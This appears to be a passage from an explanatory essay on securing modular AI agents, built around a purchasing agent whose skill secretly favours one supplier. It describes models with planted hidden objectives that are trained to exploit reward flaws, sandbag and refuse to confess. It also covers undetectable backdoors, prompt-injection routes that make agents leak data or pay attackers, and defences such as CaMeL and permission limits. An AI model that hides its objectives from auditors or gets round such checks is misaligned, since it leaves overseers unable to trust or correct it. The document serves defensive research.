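An adapter contains no instructions to read, so researchers have looked for other ways to discover what it was trained to do. They often test their methods in auditing games, where one group plants a hidden objective in a model and another tries to find it. For one such game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal that it was doing so.

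*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four auditing teams discovered the objective. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes another game in which auditors did much worse. They had to work out which of five models were deliberately underperforming on certain tasks, and they classified only one model correctly.

AuditBench uses an AI agent as the auditor, so researchers can repeat the same audit many times. Each of its 56 main models has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as self-promotion or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour by training an adapter for the same base model, which makes the benchmark especially relevant to assembled agents. They then trained the models not to confess. The auditing agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.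 An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It had another model write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text instead of answering as a chatbot. This worked particularly well on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, where the agent succeeded in up to 86.6% of audits. Continuing a document is probably similar enough to this training that the model repeats what it learned.

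The success rate depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the model, averaging 51.3% across all the tools for the easiest group and 22.2% for the hardest. The hardest models had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger of two kinds of training against confession. No tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points for this group. Tools that examine a model's internal activity helped with some of the easier models but made results slightly worse, on average, for models with the stronger anti-confession training. An attacker can choose the training method, so the results for the hardest group are probably the better guide to a deliberate attack.

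More encouragingly, a model's output can reveal what triggers its conditional behaviour, even when the auditor would not have guessed the trigger. For example, some models gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The auditing agent rarely discovered this through ordinary chat. When a tool made the models write the user's side of a conversation, they produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this clue and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

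Every model in the benchmark has a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would accuse a clean adapter. Asking a model directly can produce false accusations. In *Did you lie?* (2026), an ordinary model with no planted objective falsely confessed on 4 of 22 audit questions, including to having a hidden objective.

#### Comparing an adapted model with its base

A builder who installs an adapter usually has the base model too, and can look for differences that are too small to change an answer. Kocher and colleagues take the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens and calculate how each one changes on ordinary web text:

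change = score in the adapted model − score in the base model.

They then count which tokens most often have the largest increases. A model trained on documents about baking cakes may give "cake" a higher score even when the text is about something else. In models with planted biases, this method found tokens related to about a third of the biases, without the researchers having to guess them. An adapter that favoured supplier B might likewise raise the score of B's name in unrelated text. The same subtraction could compare a model with and without a skill in its context, but Kocher and colleagues tested only models with changed weights.

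*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) compares a model's internal activity with that of a panel of reference models. The researchers tested three small adapters, each with a planted objective; one promoted a fictional dessert brand. They found patterns of activity linked to each objective, and suppressing these patterns reduced the objectives' expression from 100% to zero without changing behaviour on the control prompts. This is good evidence that auditors can locate such an objective and switch it off, but weaker evidence that they can discover an unknown one, because the researchers analysed answers in which each adapter's objective was already visible.

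A similar limit applies to *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), which investigates models by training a limited number of their parameters a little further. The method exposed the hidden behaviour in all seven AuditBench models tested. The researchers had selected these from thirteen because they showed the behaviour in more than half of their responses to prompts designed to trigger it, and much more often than an ordinary model did. The result is impressive for strong behaviours but provides little evidence that the method would detect a slight preference.

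#### Reading an adapter without running it

It would take less work to read an adapter's purpose directly from its weights, before anyone runs it. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) tried this with 38 adapters for a small open model. For each layer, Paul calculated how large the adapter's changes were, how they were spread across directions, and how closely those directions matched those of healthy adapters. A simple classifier then sorted the adapters using these measurements.

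Paul reports the results as an AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen altered adapter than to a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect classifier scores 1. The classifier scored 1.00 at separating healthy adapters from ones trained to be less harmless or less helpful.

That result alone does not prove that the weights reveal an adapter's objective. Paul had trained the healthy adapters by one method and the harmful and unhelpful ones by another, so the classifier might have recognised only the training method. A better test compared the harmful adapters with the unhelpful ones, which shared a training method and settings. The classifier again scored 1.00, but on a test set of only five adapters.

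The classifier failed on adapters that Paul had made by a third method, which writes a change into the weights without ordinary training. It scored 0.00, rating every one as healthier than the altered adapters it had learned to recognise. The test was somewhat unrealistic, since these adapters left the model unable to write coherent text and nobody would keep one installed. But a registry's operators won't know how a stranger made an adapter, and a classifier also needs labelled examples of each objective it is meant to recognise, which are unlikely to include "favour supplier B".

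### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tools may improve these results, but cryptography sets a limit on what they can achieve. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor in a classifier that no efficient test can detect. Anyone who has the secret key can change an input very slightly and make the classifier give whatever answer they want. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The limit comes in two versions:

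- If secure digital signatures exist, a trainer can add such a backdoor to any classifier. A tester who can only submit inputs and see the answers cannot feasibly find even one input on which the original and the altered version differ.
- For two simple types of model, the backdoor stays hidden even from a tester who has all the weights and the training data. This requires the trainer to control the random numbers used in training, and certain mathematical problems to be as hard as cryptographers believe.

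The theorem does not mean that every backdoor is undetectable. Its stronger version has not been proved for large language models, and most attackers use much cruder methods. The theorem limits the search for dormant goals but doesn't cover a goal that is always active, because an undetectable backdoor must almost never affect ordinary inputs. The table-making skill changes close decisions on ordinary inputs, so a tester can still discover its preference by comparing enough decisions.

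Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that one common way of planting a backdoor cannot provide this kind of secrecy. The attacker adds examples to the training data, labelled to show which inputs should trigger the backdoor. If the trigger rule can be learned from those labels, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can repeat the training and learn a rule about as accurate as the backdoor itself. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install the backdoor this way.

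This is more useful after an attack than before one, because the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor. The proof also doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights directly or controls the random numbers. Someone who downloads a finished adapter cannot tell which method its author used.

A defender may be able to stop a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested in 2022 adding random noise to each input to disrupt the small change an attacker makes to trigger the backdoor. This works only if the defender knows roughly how large that change can be. Goldwasser and colleagues also showed that a backdoor can survive some further training, so brief retraining is not a dependable remedy.

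In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved that one can sometimes weaken or remove a backdoor without detecting it or having access to the weights. Their method works out the answer to one question from the answers to randomly chosen others. Suppose an untrusted program calculates delivery costs, and the true cost is proportional to weight. To find the cost for 7 kg, a user can pick a random weight, say 12 kg, ask for the costs of 19 kg and 12 kg, and subtract. If the program gives false answers for only a few weights, random questions will usually avoid them.

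This is possible only if the true answers have a suitable mathematical structure, and nobody has shown that choosing the best supplier has one. But the company could use a rougher version of the same idea by replacing suppliers' names with random codes before the agent compares their offers. A skill that favours B by name would then have no effect on the comparison, even if nobody discovered it. This would not help if the skill could recognise B from its products, or if a tool server had already exaggerated B's reliability.

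## What limits the harm when a compromised module gets through?

Some safeguards, like replacing suppliers' names with codes, don't depend on finding the compromised module. They are designed for the case where an attacker controls some module, and they restrict what that module can make the agent do. They are good at preventing leaks and unauthorised payments, but they do much less about a preference for supplier B, because the agent is allowed to order from B.

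### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept a file of usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user entered the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked only that the compiler had permission to write there, so the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

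The compiler acted for both the user and the company, and it had no way to tell the operating system whose authority it was using for each file. Hardy's solution was to replace file names with capabilities, tokens that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. A user with no token for the billing file could not have directed the compiler to it. Blocking certain file names would not have solved the problem, because users sometimes had good reasons to write to other directories, and someone would have had to update the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared.

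An AI agent can become a confused deputy in the same way. The purchasing agent can read company files, message suppliers and place orders, and it also follows instructions from the people who wrote its skills. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh et al., 2026) points out that installing a skill gives the agent no new permissions. It lets the skill's author direct how the agent uses the permissions it already has. Every module can therefore use all of the agent's permissions.

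Pandey and colleagues examined 6,309 skills from two marketplaces. Half contained evidence that they could run commands on the computer, and 13% contained evidence that they could reach passwords or other credentials. The skill format has a field for listing tools, but it doesn't restrict which tools a skill can use. In at least one major agent, listing a tool removes its confirmation prompt and leaves every other tool available.

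### Least privilege and isolation

The principle of least privilege is that a program should have only the permissions it needs for its job. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScope*, apply this to skills by asking what the user's current request requires. In one example, a skill for tracking work sessions also told the agent to send its report to an outside account, along with the user's command history. A request to see the last seven days of work needs neither the outside account nor the command history. They confirmed unnecessary or unauthorised actions in 6,590 of 68,312 skills. When they rewrote skills so that such actions ran only if the task called for them, the number of these actions fell by 88.56%, and the agent could still complete every legitimate task in the test.

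Least privilege for each module also requires isolation. Once a model has read the user's request, three skills and a supplier's email in one context, no outside program can determine which of them caused the next tool call, so it can't apply one skill's permissions to that call. A builder can avoid this by running the skill in a subagent with its own context and tools. The table shows how different arrangements would affect the purchasing agent.

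| Arrangement | What the table-making skill could make the agent do |
|---|---|
| One context, all permissions | Read any company file, message anyone, place any order |
| Least privilege for the whole agent | The same, but only with the files and tools that purchasing requires |
| A check on each order | Order only from approved suppliers and within a spending limit |
| A subagent that can only read quotes | Return a table |

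Current products offer some protection. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) notes that Claude Code's subagents can combine particular skills with separately configured tool permissions. Claude Code can also restrict access to files and the network, but *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that users have to turn this on. Without permission prompts or a list of permitted tools, a skill can do whatever the user can do on the computer. *SkillGuard* (2026) proposes permission lists like those of Android apps, which the agent program would enforce while the skill runs.

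Restricting which tools an agent can use isn't enough if one of them is powerful. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined three widely used toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's Agent Toolkit. By default, all three limit which tools an agent has, but none checks whether the values in each call are authorised. An agent with a payment tool could therefore send money to any account whose number has the right format.

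Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, checks each call against a list of approved payees and a spending limit, neither of which the model can edit. It blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it and all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that could see the reasons for earlier refusals. The same check works against a compromised adapter because it does not depend on why the model made the call.

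### Tracking where information came from

A fixed list of payees doesn't help with values that an agent has to look up, such as a new contact's email address. Information-flow control labels each piece of information with where it came from or who may see it, and uses the label to restrict what the agent does with it. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning, 2025) applies this to agents.

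CaMeL builds on a design that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model reads the user's request and plans the tool calls, but never sees untrusted material such as emails and web pages. A quarantined model reads that material but has no tools. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison describes a flaw that DeepMind found in the design. If the user wants to send Bob a document and Bob's address is in meeting notes, an instruction hidden in the notes could make the quarantined model return an attacker's address. The agent would then follow the correct plan but send the document to the attacker.

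CaMeL closes this gap by tracking the address as well as protecting the plan. In Willison's example, the user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

1. The privileged model, which sees only the request, writes a short program. The program gets the email, has the quarantined model extract the address, and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It gets the email and labels it as untrusted.
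3. The quarantined model extracts an address. The interpreter gives the address the same label, because it came from the email.
4. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter applies a rule that the recipient must be trusted. If the address is not one that the user already trusts, the interpreter can ask for approval.

A malicious email can therefore change the address, but it can't add a step to the plan. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that the labels also record who may read each value, so a rule can stop the agent from sending a confidential file to someone without access to it.

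#### Results and costs

Researchers usually test such systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) gives CaMeL's published results for agents built on GPT-4o. Attacks succeeded 57.7% of the time against an undefended agent and never against CaMeL. But without an attack, CaMeL completed 53.6% of tasks, compared with 83.0% for the undefended agent. It also used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens.

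Later tests found a similar pattern. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the paper's own system completed 59 and let a small share of attacks through. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands ran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. With GPT-5.2, it completed 32 of 48 runs with its rules on data turned off and 18 with them turned on. Much of the loss therefore comes from those rules, not from separating the two models.

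Planning in advance also has a drawback that rarely shows up in AgentDojo. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan in response to what it finds. It introduces 60 tasks that all require this, including 20 about shopping. CaMeL's usefulness fell sharply on these tasks, and *AutoDojo* (2026) notes that it completed no tasks with any of the models tested. Its attack success rate was also zero, but that means little when the agent completes no tasks. A purchasing agent would often have to replan, for example when a chair is out of stock.

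#### What newer systems improve

Garby and colleagues also found ways for secrets to leak without being tracked by CaMeL. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when a secret determines how the program changes it. An attacker can arrange for a variable to stay unchanged when, for example, a bank balance is above a certain amount. CaMeL then adds no mark, so the program can send the variable to an outsider, who can infer that the balance is above that amount.

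The agent RANDORI uses a small programming language designed to rule out such leaks. A proof checker verified that every program written in the language satisfies a form of non-interference. RANDORI first practises its plan on made-up data, so it can correct mistakes without reading untrusted material. The plan can also specify in advance that a particular untrusted value will be accepted. RANDORI completed 36 of 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL with its rules on. Across three models, it resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks.

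Both successful attacks involved the same task, in which the user told the agent to read a file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file's contents. If the agent had refused to act on any file, it couldn't have done what the user asked. The label shows that the instructions came from the file, but not whether they are good.

Other systems improve different parts of the design:

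- Nikolaou and colleagues check the whole plan before any tool runs. They can reject a plan that disconnects a computer without approval, for example, instead of discovering the problem at the last step.
- *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that its agent completed about twice as many messaging tasks as CaMeL with rules turned on. The improvement may be smaller, since the figures that Garby and colleagues quote for this approach are 8 of 21 tasks, against 7 for CaMeL.
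- Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, extend the labels to an agent's memory. When the agent plans a later task, the planner sees a description of each stored result but not its contents, and the original label stays attached.

#### Where does a skill fit?

The benchmarks mostly test malicious emails, files and web pages. An agent can treat these as data, but it is supposed to follow a skill's instructions. If CaMeL's privileged model reads the table-making skill, the skill's author can shape the plan from the start. If only the quarantined model reads it, the skill can influence the values that model returns, but the agent can't learn a new procedure from it.

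Tool servers cause a similar problem because their descriptions can influence the planner. Girrens and Wang offer a mode in which the planner uses only the user's request to decide what kinds of tools it needs, and the system then matches these to the installed tools. The task fails if there is no match. An adapter is more dangerous because it can change the privileged model itself. CaMeL's rules would still block some harmful actions, but the plan would no longer be trustworthy.

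### Checks on combinations

Spera's theorem shows that checking permissions one at a time can miss an unsafe combination. *Unsafe Only in Combination* (ICML 2026) estimates how much extra risk arises when elements such as an untrusted message, a private database and a tool that can send data out occur together. It does this by converting existing security tests into matched versions.

Its defence, CAPSPLIT-IB, represents each dangerous combination as a weighted hyperedge. Unlike an ordinary network edge, which connects two points, a hyperedge can connect three or more, so it can represent a danger that no pair creates. When a tool call would be unsafe, the system looks for the least disruptive change that would make it safe. For example, if the purchasing agent were about to email its price limits to a supplier, such a system might remove the limits and send the rest of the email.

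In the paper's main tests, this interaction barrier reduced attack success from 27.03% to 1.18%. Agents using it also completed more context-dependent tasks than agents using information-flow defences. This is promising because blocking every action that untrusted information has influenced also blocks useful work, and the barrier avoids some of that loss. But it can repair only the combinations that it represents as dangerous.

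*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attaches the restriction to the information instead. Each value carries a set of permitted destinations, and rewriting or summarising the information never adds to that set. A result made from several values may go only to destinations permitted for all of them. For example, if the price limits may go to the purchasing and finance departments, and a supplier's quote may go to purchasing and that supplier, a summary of both may go only to purchasing.

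### Limits on subagents

An agent that delegates work can also pass on too much authority. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, describes each agent's authority by its permitted resources R, actions A and classes of data D, plus the combinations of actions X that it may not perform. A subagent's authority combines the main agent's limits (subscript 1) with the limits of the subagent's own role (subscript 2):

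(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

A subagent may do only what both the main agent's limits and its own role permit, and it inherits every ban from either one. If the main agent may read quotes and place orders, and the subagent's role permits reading quotes and searching the web, the subagent may only read quotes. The system also sets a budget for the total damage an agent could do. The budget can't grow as authority passes down the chain, and anything that agents higher up have used counts against it. A compromised subagent therefore can't do anything that the agent above it wasn't permitted to do.

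Muruaga tested this on AgentDojo by inserting malicious tool calls directly, so the results don't depend on whether the model resists an attack. The limits cut the success rate of attacks that sent data or money out from 75–100%, depending on the kind of task, to zero. The rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive attacks and from 90.5% to 12.1% for attacks that manipulated records or bookings. Most of the attacks that still worked used a kind of action that the legitimate task also required.

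The limits lowered the rate of completed tasks by 13.9 percentage points, or 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve high-impact actions. They also depend on a complete list of banned combinations. In a separate test, the full list stopped all 544 attempts to steal data, but when one pair was missing, 39.9% of attempts succeeded. An attacker can also spread the steps over several sessions, because the system does not keep its record of an agent's actions after a session ends.

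Restricting a subagent's permissions does not ensure that its instructions are trustworthy. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One agent retrieved information about job applicants from a database that contained a malicious instruction. The main agent treated the information as untrusted, but included it in a request to the agent that sent messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it followed the instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

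Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Few attacks got past CaMeL on each agent, but the example shows how an attacker who understands the system could bypass that protection.

### Testing the limits on supplier B

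Suppose the purchasing agent has all these protections. The table-making skill runs in a subagent that can only read quotes and return a table. Supplier B is on the approved list, its chairs are within the spending limit, and ordering them reveals no secrets. Every check passes, but B still wins nearly all the close decisions. Muruaga explicitly excludes this kind of harm, using the term "alignment boundary" for the line between an unauthorised action and a poor choice among authorised ones.

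CaMeL has the same limitation. If its plan is to collect the quotes, compare them and order from the winner, the winner's name depends on untrusted information. If the rules accept any approved supplier, the order to B goes through. If they require the name to come from a trusted source, the agent can't order from anyone, because the user doesn't know which supplier is best until someone has compared the quotes. Writing both possible orders into the plan wouldn't help, because untrusted information can still determine which of a plan's branches the agent follows, as Peters-Gill and colleagues note.

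A stricter rule would require the agent to place the same orders with the skill as without it. This would remove the preference for B completely, but it would also make the skill useless for choosing suppliers. Girrens and Wang found a similar loss of usefulness outside purchasing. Their checks on untrusted information cut AgentDojo attacks to zero, but the share of tasks completed fell from 53.0% to 29.0%, mainly because many legitimate tasks require the agent to act on outside information.

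For some skills, the company could limit the skill's influence to what its job requires. A table of quotes needs one row per supplier and figures that match the original offers. An ordinary program could check these and discard everything else, including the advice to raise B's score. This works because the skill's job is to copy information. If its job were to judge quality, the program would have no correct answer to compare with the judgement.

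Even if the company can't remove an agent's preference for a supplier, it can limit how much that preference costs. For example, it could block any order priced more than 2% above the cheapest offer that meets the company's requirements. If it spends $500,000 a year under this rule, it can overpay by at most about $10,000, whichever supplier the agent prefers. This limit assumes the prices are correct and the requirements cover everything that matters. A supplier with slightly worse chairs or slower repairs could still benefit from the agent's preference.

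The table separates harms that the company can limit without knowing the agent's goal from those that still depend on it.

| Harm | What the company can limit by design | What still depends on the agent's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking price limits | Which information can reach outsiders | How the agent uses the limits in its own decisions |
| Paying an attacker | Who can receive money | Which approved supplier gets paid |
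| Overspending | The amount of each order and the total | Whether the agent spends the permitted amount well |
| Damaging records | Which records the agent can change | Whether the permitted changes are correct |
| Favouring supplier B | The extra price the company can pay | Which of the similar offers wins |
| Giving biased advice | Which actions the agent can take itself | What the agent recommends to a person |

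The limits in the middle column hold only if every action passes through the checks, the rules cover every route to the harm, and the attacker can't alter the system that enforces the rules. These limits don't depend on the model recognising or resisting an attack.

Biased advice is the hardest of these harms to limit because the agent may take no action that a program could block. ScopeGate, for example, does not restrict what an agent tells its user. If the purchasing agent only recommended suppliers and an employee placed the orders, the spending rules would apply to the employee's purchases, but the skill could still bias the agent's recommendation and lead the employee to choose B.

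## What assurance would be adequate?

Even if a company limits an agent's actions, the agent can still make biased choices and give biased advice. Before relying on either, the company needs some reason to believe that the agent, with everything installed, is still pursuing the assigned goal. In aviation and nuclear power, engineers set out such reasons in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. AI companies have begun to borrow the idea. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants to build safety cases out of specific claims that can be tested against evidence. Each claim should specify the risks and conditions it covers, and the case has to state its assumptions, uncertainties and remaining risk.

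### A safety case for the purchasing agent

The top claim for the purchasing agent should be narrow enough to test, unlike "the agent is safe". One such claim is that, with this list of modules and for office equipment costing up to $500,000 a year, the agent can't leak price limits or pay strangers, and any hidden preference costs the company no more than it can tolerate. This claim depends on four others.

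| Subclaim | Evidence it needs | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Known modules: the agent runs exactly what the company assessed | An inventory with a hash for every file, which the agent program checks at loading, and the versions of the model and tool servers | A tool server that changes its results while every file stays the same |
| Bounded actions: no module can push the agent past stated limits | The rules, an argument that every action passes through them, and tests that insert harmful calls directly | A route around the checks, or a dangerous combination missing from the rules |
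| No hidden change of objective: the agent chooses much as a clean version would | Comparisons with and without the modules on realistic orders, including some with suppliers' names swapped | A condition that the testers never tried |
| Valid after updates: the other claims stay true as the agent changes | A list of changes that require new tests, and a program that reduces permissions until someone runs them | A change that nobody thought to list, such as a new memory entry |

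If the inventory of modules is wrong, the test results apply to a different agent. The inventory should therefore come from the program that loads the modules rather than from the agent itself, because the modules would influence the agent's answer.

The claim about bounded actions can hold even if the claim about objectives is false, so a company should use limits on actions to reduce what it has to claim about objectives. The 2% price rule caps overpayment at about $10,000 a year, whatever the agent's objective is. The claim about objectives then has to cover only what the price rule doesn't limit, such as slightly worse chairs or slower repairs, so it can be more modest. For example, the company might claim that the modules together move no supplier's share of close decisions by more than five percentage points.

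The comparison assumes that someone has already assessed the base model, because comparing the model with itself won't reveal a preference it had from the start. It also assumes that the "clean" version contains nothing that could introduce the preference being tested for. If both versions share a memory full of past orders to B, both may favour B and the comparison will show no difference.

### Certifying a module under stated conditions

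Testing every combination of modules is hopeless, so it would help to certify modules separately in a way that still allows conclusions about the whole. Software engineers do this with assume-guarantee contracts. A contract has an assumption, which is a condition on everything around the module, and a guarantee, which is a condition that the module meets whenever the assumption holds. Take two contracts for the purchasing agent:

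- Catalogue server. Assumption: the request names a product. Guarantee: the reply contains each approved supplier's current offer, unaltered.
- Table-making skill. Assumption: the input contains the current offers, unaltered. Guarantee: the output has one row per offer, with the same figures and nothing else.

The server's guarantee supplies what the skill's contract assumes, so the company can conclude that the table will be correct without testing the server and skill together. If an employee then installs a currency converter that rewrites prices on their way from the server to the skill, both original modules still satisfy their contracts, but the table may be wrong because the skill no longer receives unaltered offers. The contracts also narrow the search for the fault, since the company needs to check only the converter.

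Contracts can give false assurance when each assumes what the other guarantees. Suppose a rating module gives correct ratings provided that the order history reflects merit, and an ordering module produces a history that reflects merit provided that the ratings are correct. Both contracts can hold while an inflated rating for B and a long record of orders to B sustain each other. The usual solution is to make each guarantee depend only on earlier events and to have someone check the starting point independently. Here that means auditing the order history before either module uses it.

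A guarantee's value depends on the kind of module it covers. In their survey of skills, Jiang and colleagues observe that code permits static analysis, unit tests and sandboxing, while skills written in natural language are hard to check in any of these ways. The table-making skill is a favourable case because an ordinary program can check its output against the original offers. The guarantee then comes from the checking program, so it holds whatever the skill's instructions contain.

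OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026), a draft list of risks and recommended defences, proposes a file format that serves as a contract for skills. Each skill declares the files it may read and write, the sites it may contact, whether it may run commands, and a risk level from L0 (safe) to L3 (destructive). A signature and a hash tie these declarations to particular files. The risk level is meant to let a company approve some skills automatically. But the table-making skill needs no network access or commands, so it would probably qualify for one of the lowest levels even with its advice about B. The format's permissions all concern actions, and the closest it comes to stating a skill's purpose is a free-text description that the skill's author is supposed to keep honest.

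#### Why goals don't fit

A guarantee such as "never contacts an outside address" is fairly easy to write and enforce, because a program can block any attempt to contact one. No single order breaks a guarantee such as "doesn't change the agent's goal", so a program has no specific event to block. That guarantee also requires a definition of the goal, which the company's instructions don't fully provide because they don't cover borderline cases.

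One could try a numerical contract. Suppose a certified module may raise the odds of choosing any supplier over an equally good rival by at most 10%. Even odds then become 1.1 to 1, and a supplier that would have won 50% of close calls wins at most 52.4%. That sounds harmless, but if ten modules all push the same way, and their effects on the odds multiply, the odds become

1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 to 1,

and the favoured supplier wins 72%. The company would have to set a total for the installed set and share it out among the modules, much as it would a budget.

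Such a contract would also take a lot of testing to check. For an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 52.4%, a tester needs about 7,000 close decisions with the module and 7,000 without. The multiplication also assumes that each module has the same effect whatever else is present, which the experiments on pairs of skills contradict. And the result would hold for only one base model, because models differ so much in how they respond to the same skill. The number is still worth recording as a target for tests of the whole agent, but a certifier couldn't attach it to a module as a guarantee without further testing.

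### What high percentages establish

Suppose a company installs 50 modules, each with a 99.9% chance of being sound. If these chances are independent, the probability that all 50 are sound is

0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.951,

or about 95%. To reach 99% for the whole set, each module would need a 99.98% chance. Even then the company would know only that each module is sound by itself, and sound modules can combine badly.

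The probability that every module is sound is at least 95% even if failures cluster, because fifty chances of 0.1% can't add up to more than 5%. But clustering makes it more likely that many modules fail together. If failures are independent, the chance that a particular ten are all unsound is one in 10³⁰. If one person controls all ten, it is about one in a thousand. That person can also design the ten to work together while each looks harmless in isolation, so the argument that several modules would have to fail at once is weak against an attacker.

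Attackers have a larger effect on the 99.9% figure itself. Such a figure typically describes a module drawn at random from a large registry, but people search for modules that do a particular job. If attackers have copied the popular quote-comparing skills, an employee who searches for one might find five results, one of them compromised. The employee's chance of choosing a sound module is then closer to 80% than 99.9%, although the registry's average hasn't changed. Attackers can also submit modules repeatedly. If a scanner misses 1% of malicious modules and an attacker submits 300 versions, each with an independent 1% chance of getting through, the probability that at least one does is about 95%.

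Test runs have similar limits. If an agent fails in a fraction p of runs, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.001. After 3,000 clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1 in 1,000. An agent that places 10,000 orders a year could still fail ten times a year without contradicting this result. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean runs, so the company would need about three million of them to bring it down to one in a million.

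The bound applies only to runs like the ones tested. Suppose a compromised skill favours B only on orders above $50,000, and six of the 3,000 test orders were that large. For those orders alone, six clean runs leave an upper bound of 39%. If none of the test orders were that large, the tests would provide no evidence about such orders. In ordinary engineering, a condition usually goes untested because it is rare, but an attacker can choose a condition because testers are unlikely to try it.

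A mild preference for B shows up only in the pattern of an agent's choices. So 3,000 runs without an obvious failure are no evidence against such a preference unless someone compares that pattern with a clean agent's.

Drawing the test cases from real work would partly address this. The company could pick 5% of live orders at random, give each to a second copy of the agent without the modules under test, and compare the results. Large orders would then appear in the sample as often as they do in practice, and the compromised skill could not detect which orders were sampled. Rare conditions would still take a long time to accumulate, so it makes sense to also compare every order above some value. This takes extra computation, and some of the harm may occur before the pattern is visible, but it provides better evidence than a much larger set of invented orders.

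### When a change calls for a new assessment

A safety case applies to a particular list of modules, so in principle any change to the list invalidates it. Repeating every test after every change would be wasteful. Contracts help to decide which tests to repeat.

| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| A new version of a skill | Its contract, and the agent's choices if the instructions have changed |
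| A newly installed module | Its contract, any assumption it could break for other modules, and forbidden combinations |
| A new base model | All comparisons of the agent's choices |
| A skill the agent wrote itself | The same as for an installed module, and also the records behind the skill |
| A different tool server, market or data format, with no change to the files | A sample of recent live orders |

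A system based on hashes would miss the case in the last row. Jiang and colleagues point out that a skill can become unsafe when its surroundings change, and that an attacker can arrange this without touching the skill. They found little in current systems that would detect such drift in advance. OWASP adds that rescanning is worthwhile even when nothing has changed, because scanners improve.

People would struggle to review all these changes. If a company had 500 agents that each wrote one skill a day, and each skill took fifteen minutes to review, it would need 125 hours of review a day. That is sixteen people working full time, each judging 32 skills a day without growing careless. Jiang and colleagues make the general point that manual validation "cannot keep pace with growing agent deployments". They suggest treating a new skill like a change to a program and requiring it to pass automatic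 tests on unseen tasks before it enters the library.

Automatic tests can keep pace with changes in permissions, because a program can compare two lists of permissions in an instant, but not with changes in objectives if each new skill needs thousands of comparisons. Approving releases instead of individual skills would take less testing. Agents could save their new skills as drafts, and once a week the company would assemble the useful ones into a shared library and compare agents using that library with a clean version. One large test would replace some 2,500 small ones over a five-day week. If it failed, someone would still have to find the skill responsible, and in the meantime the agents would lose up to a week's benefit from what they had learned.

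Jiang and colleagues propose another way to postpone full approval. At first, the agent would see only a skill's name and description. It could then read the skill's instructions, later use the skill under supervision, and finally use it without approval for each step. A skill would be promoted for good behaviour and demoted after one safety violation. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the second stage is less secure than it looks, because an agent that has read the instructions can act on them with its ordinary tools. The scheme would limit an untried skill's influence in its first weeks, when crude attacks are likely to become apparent. It would do little against a dormant goal, which can stay inactive until promotion, or against a preference for B, which never produces a violation.

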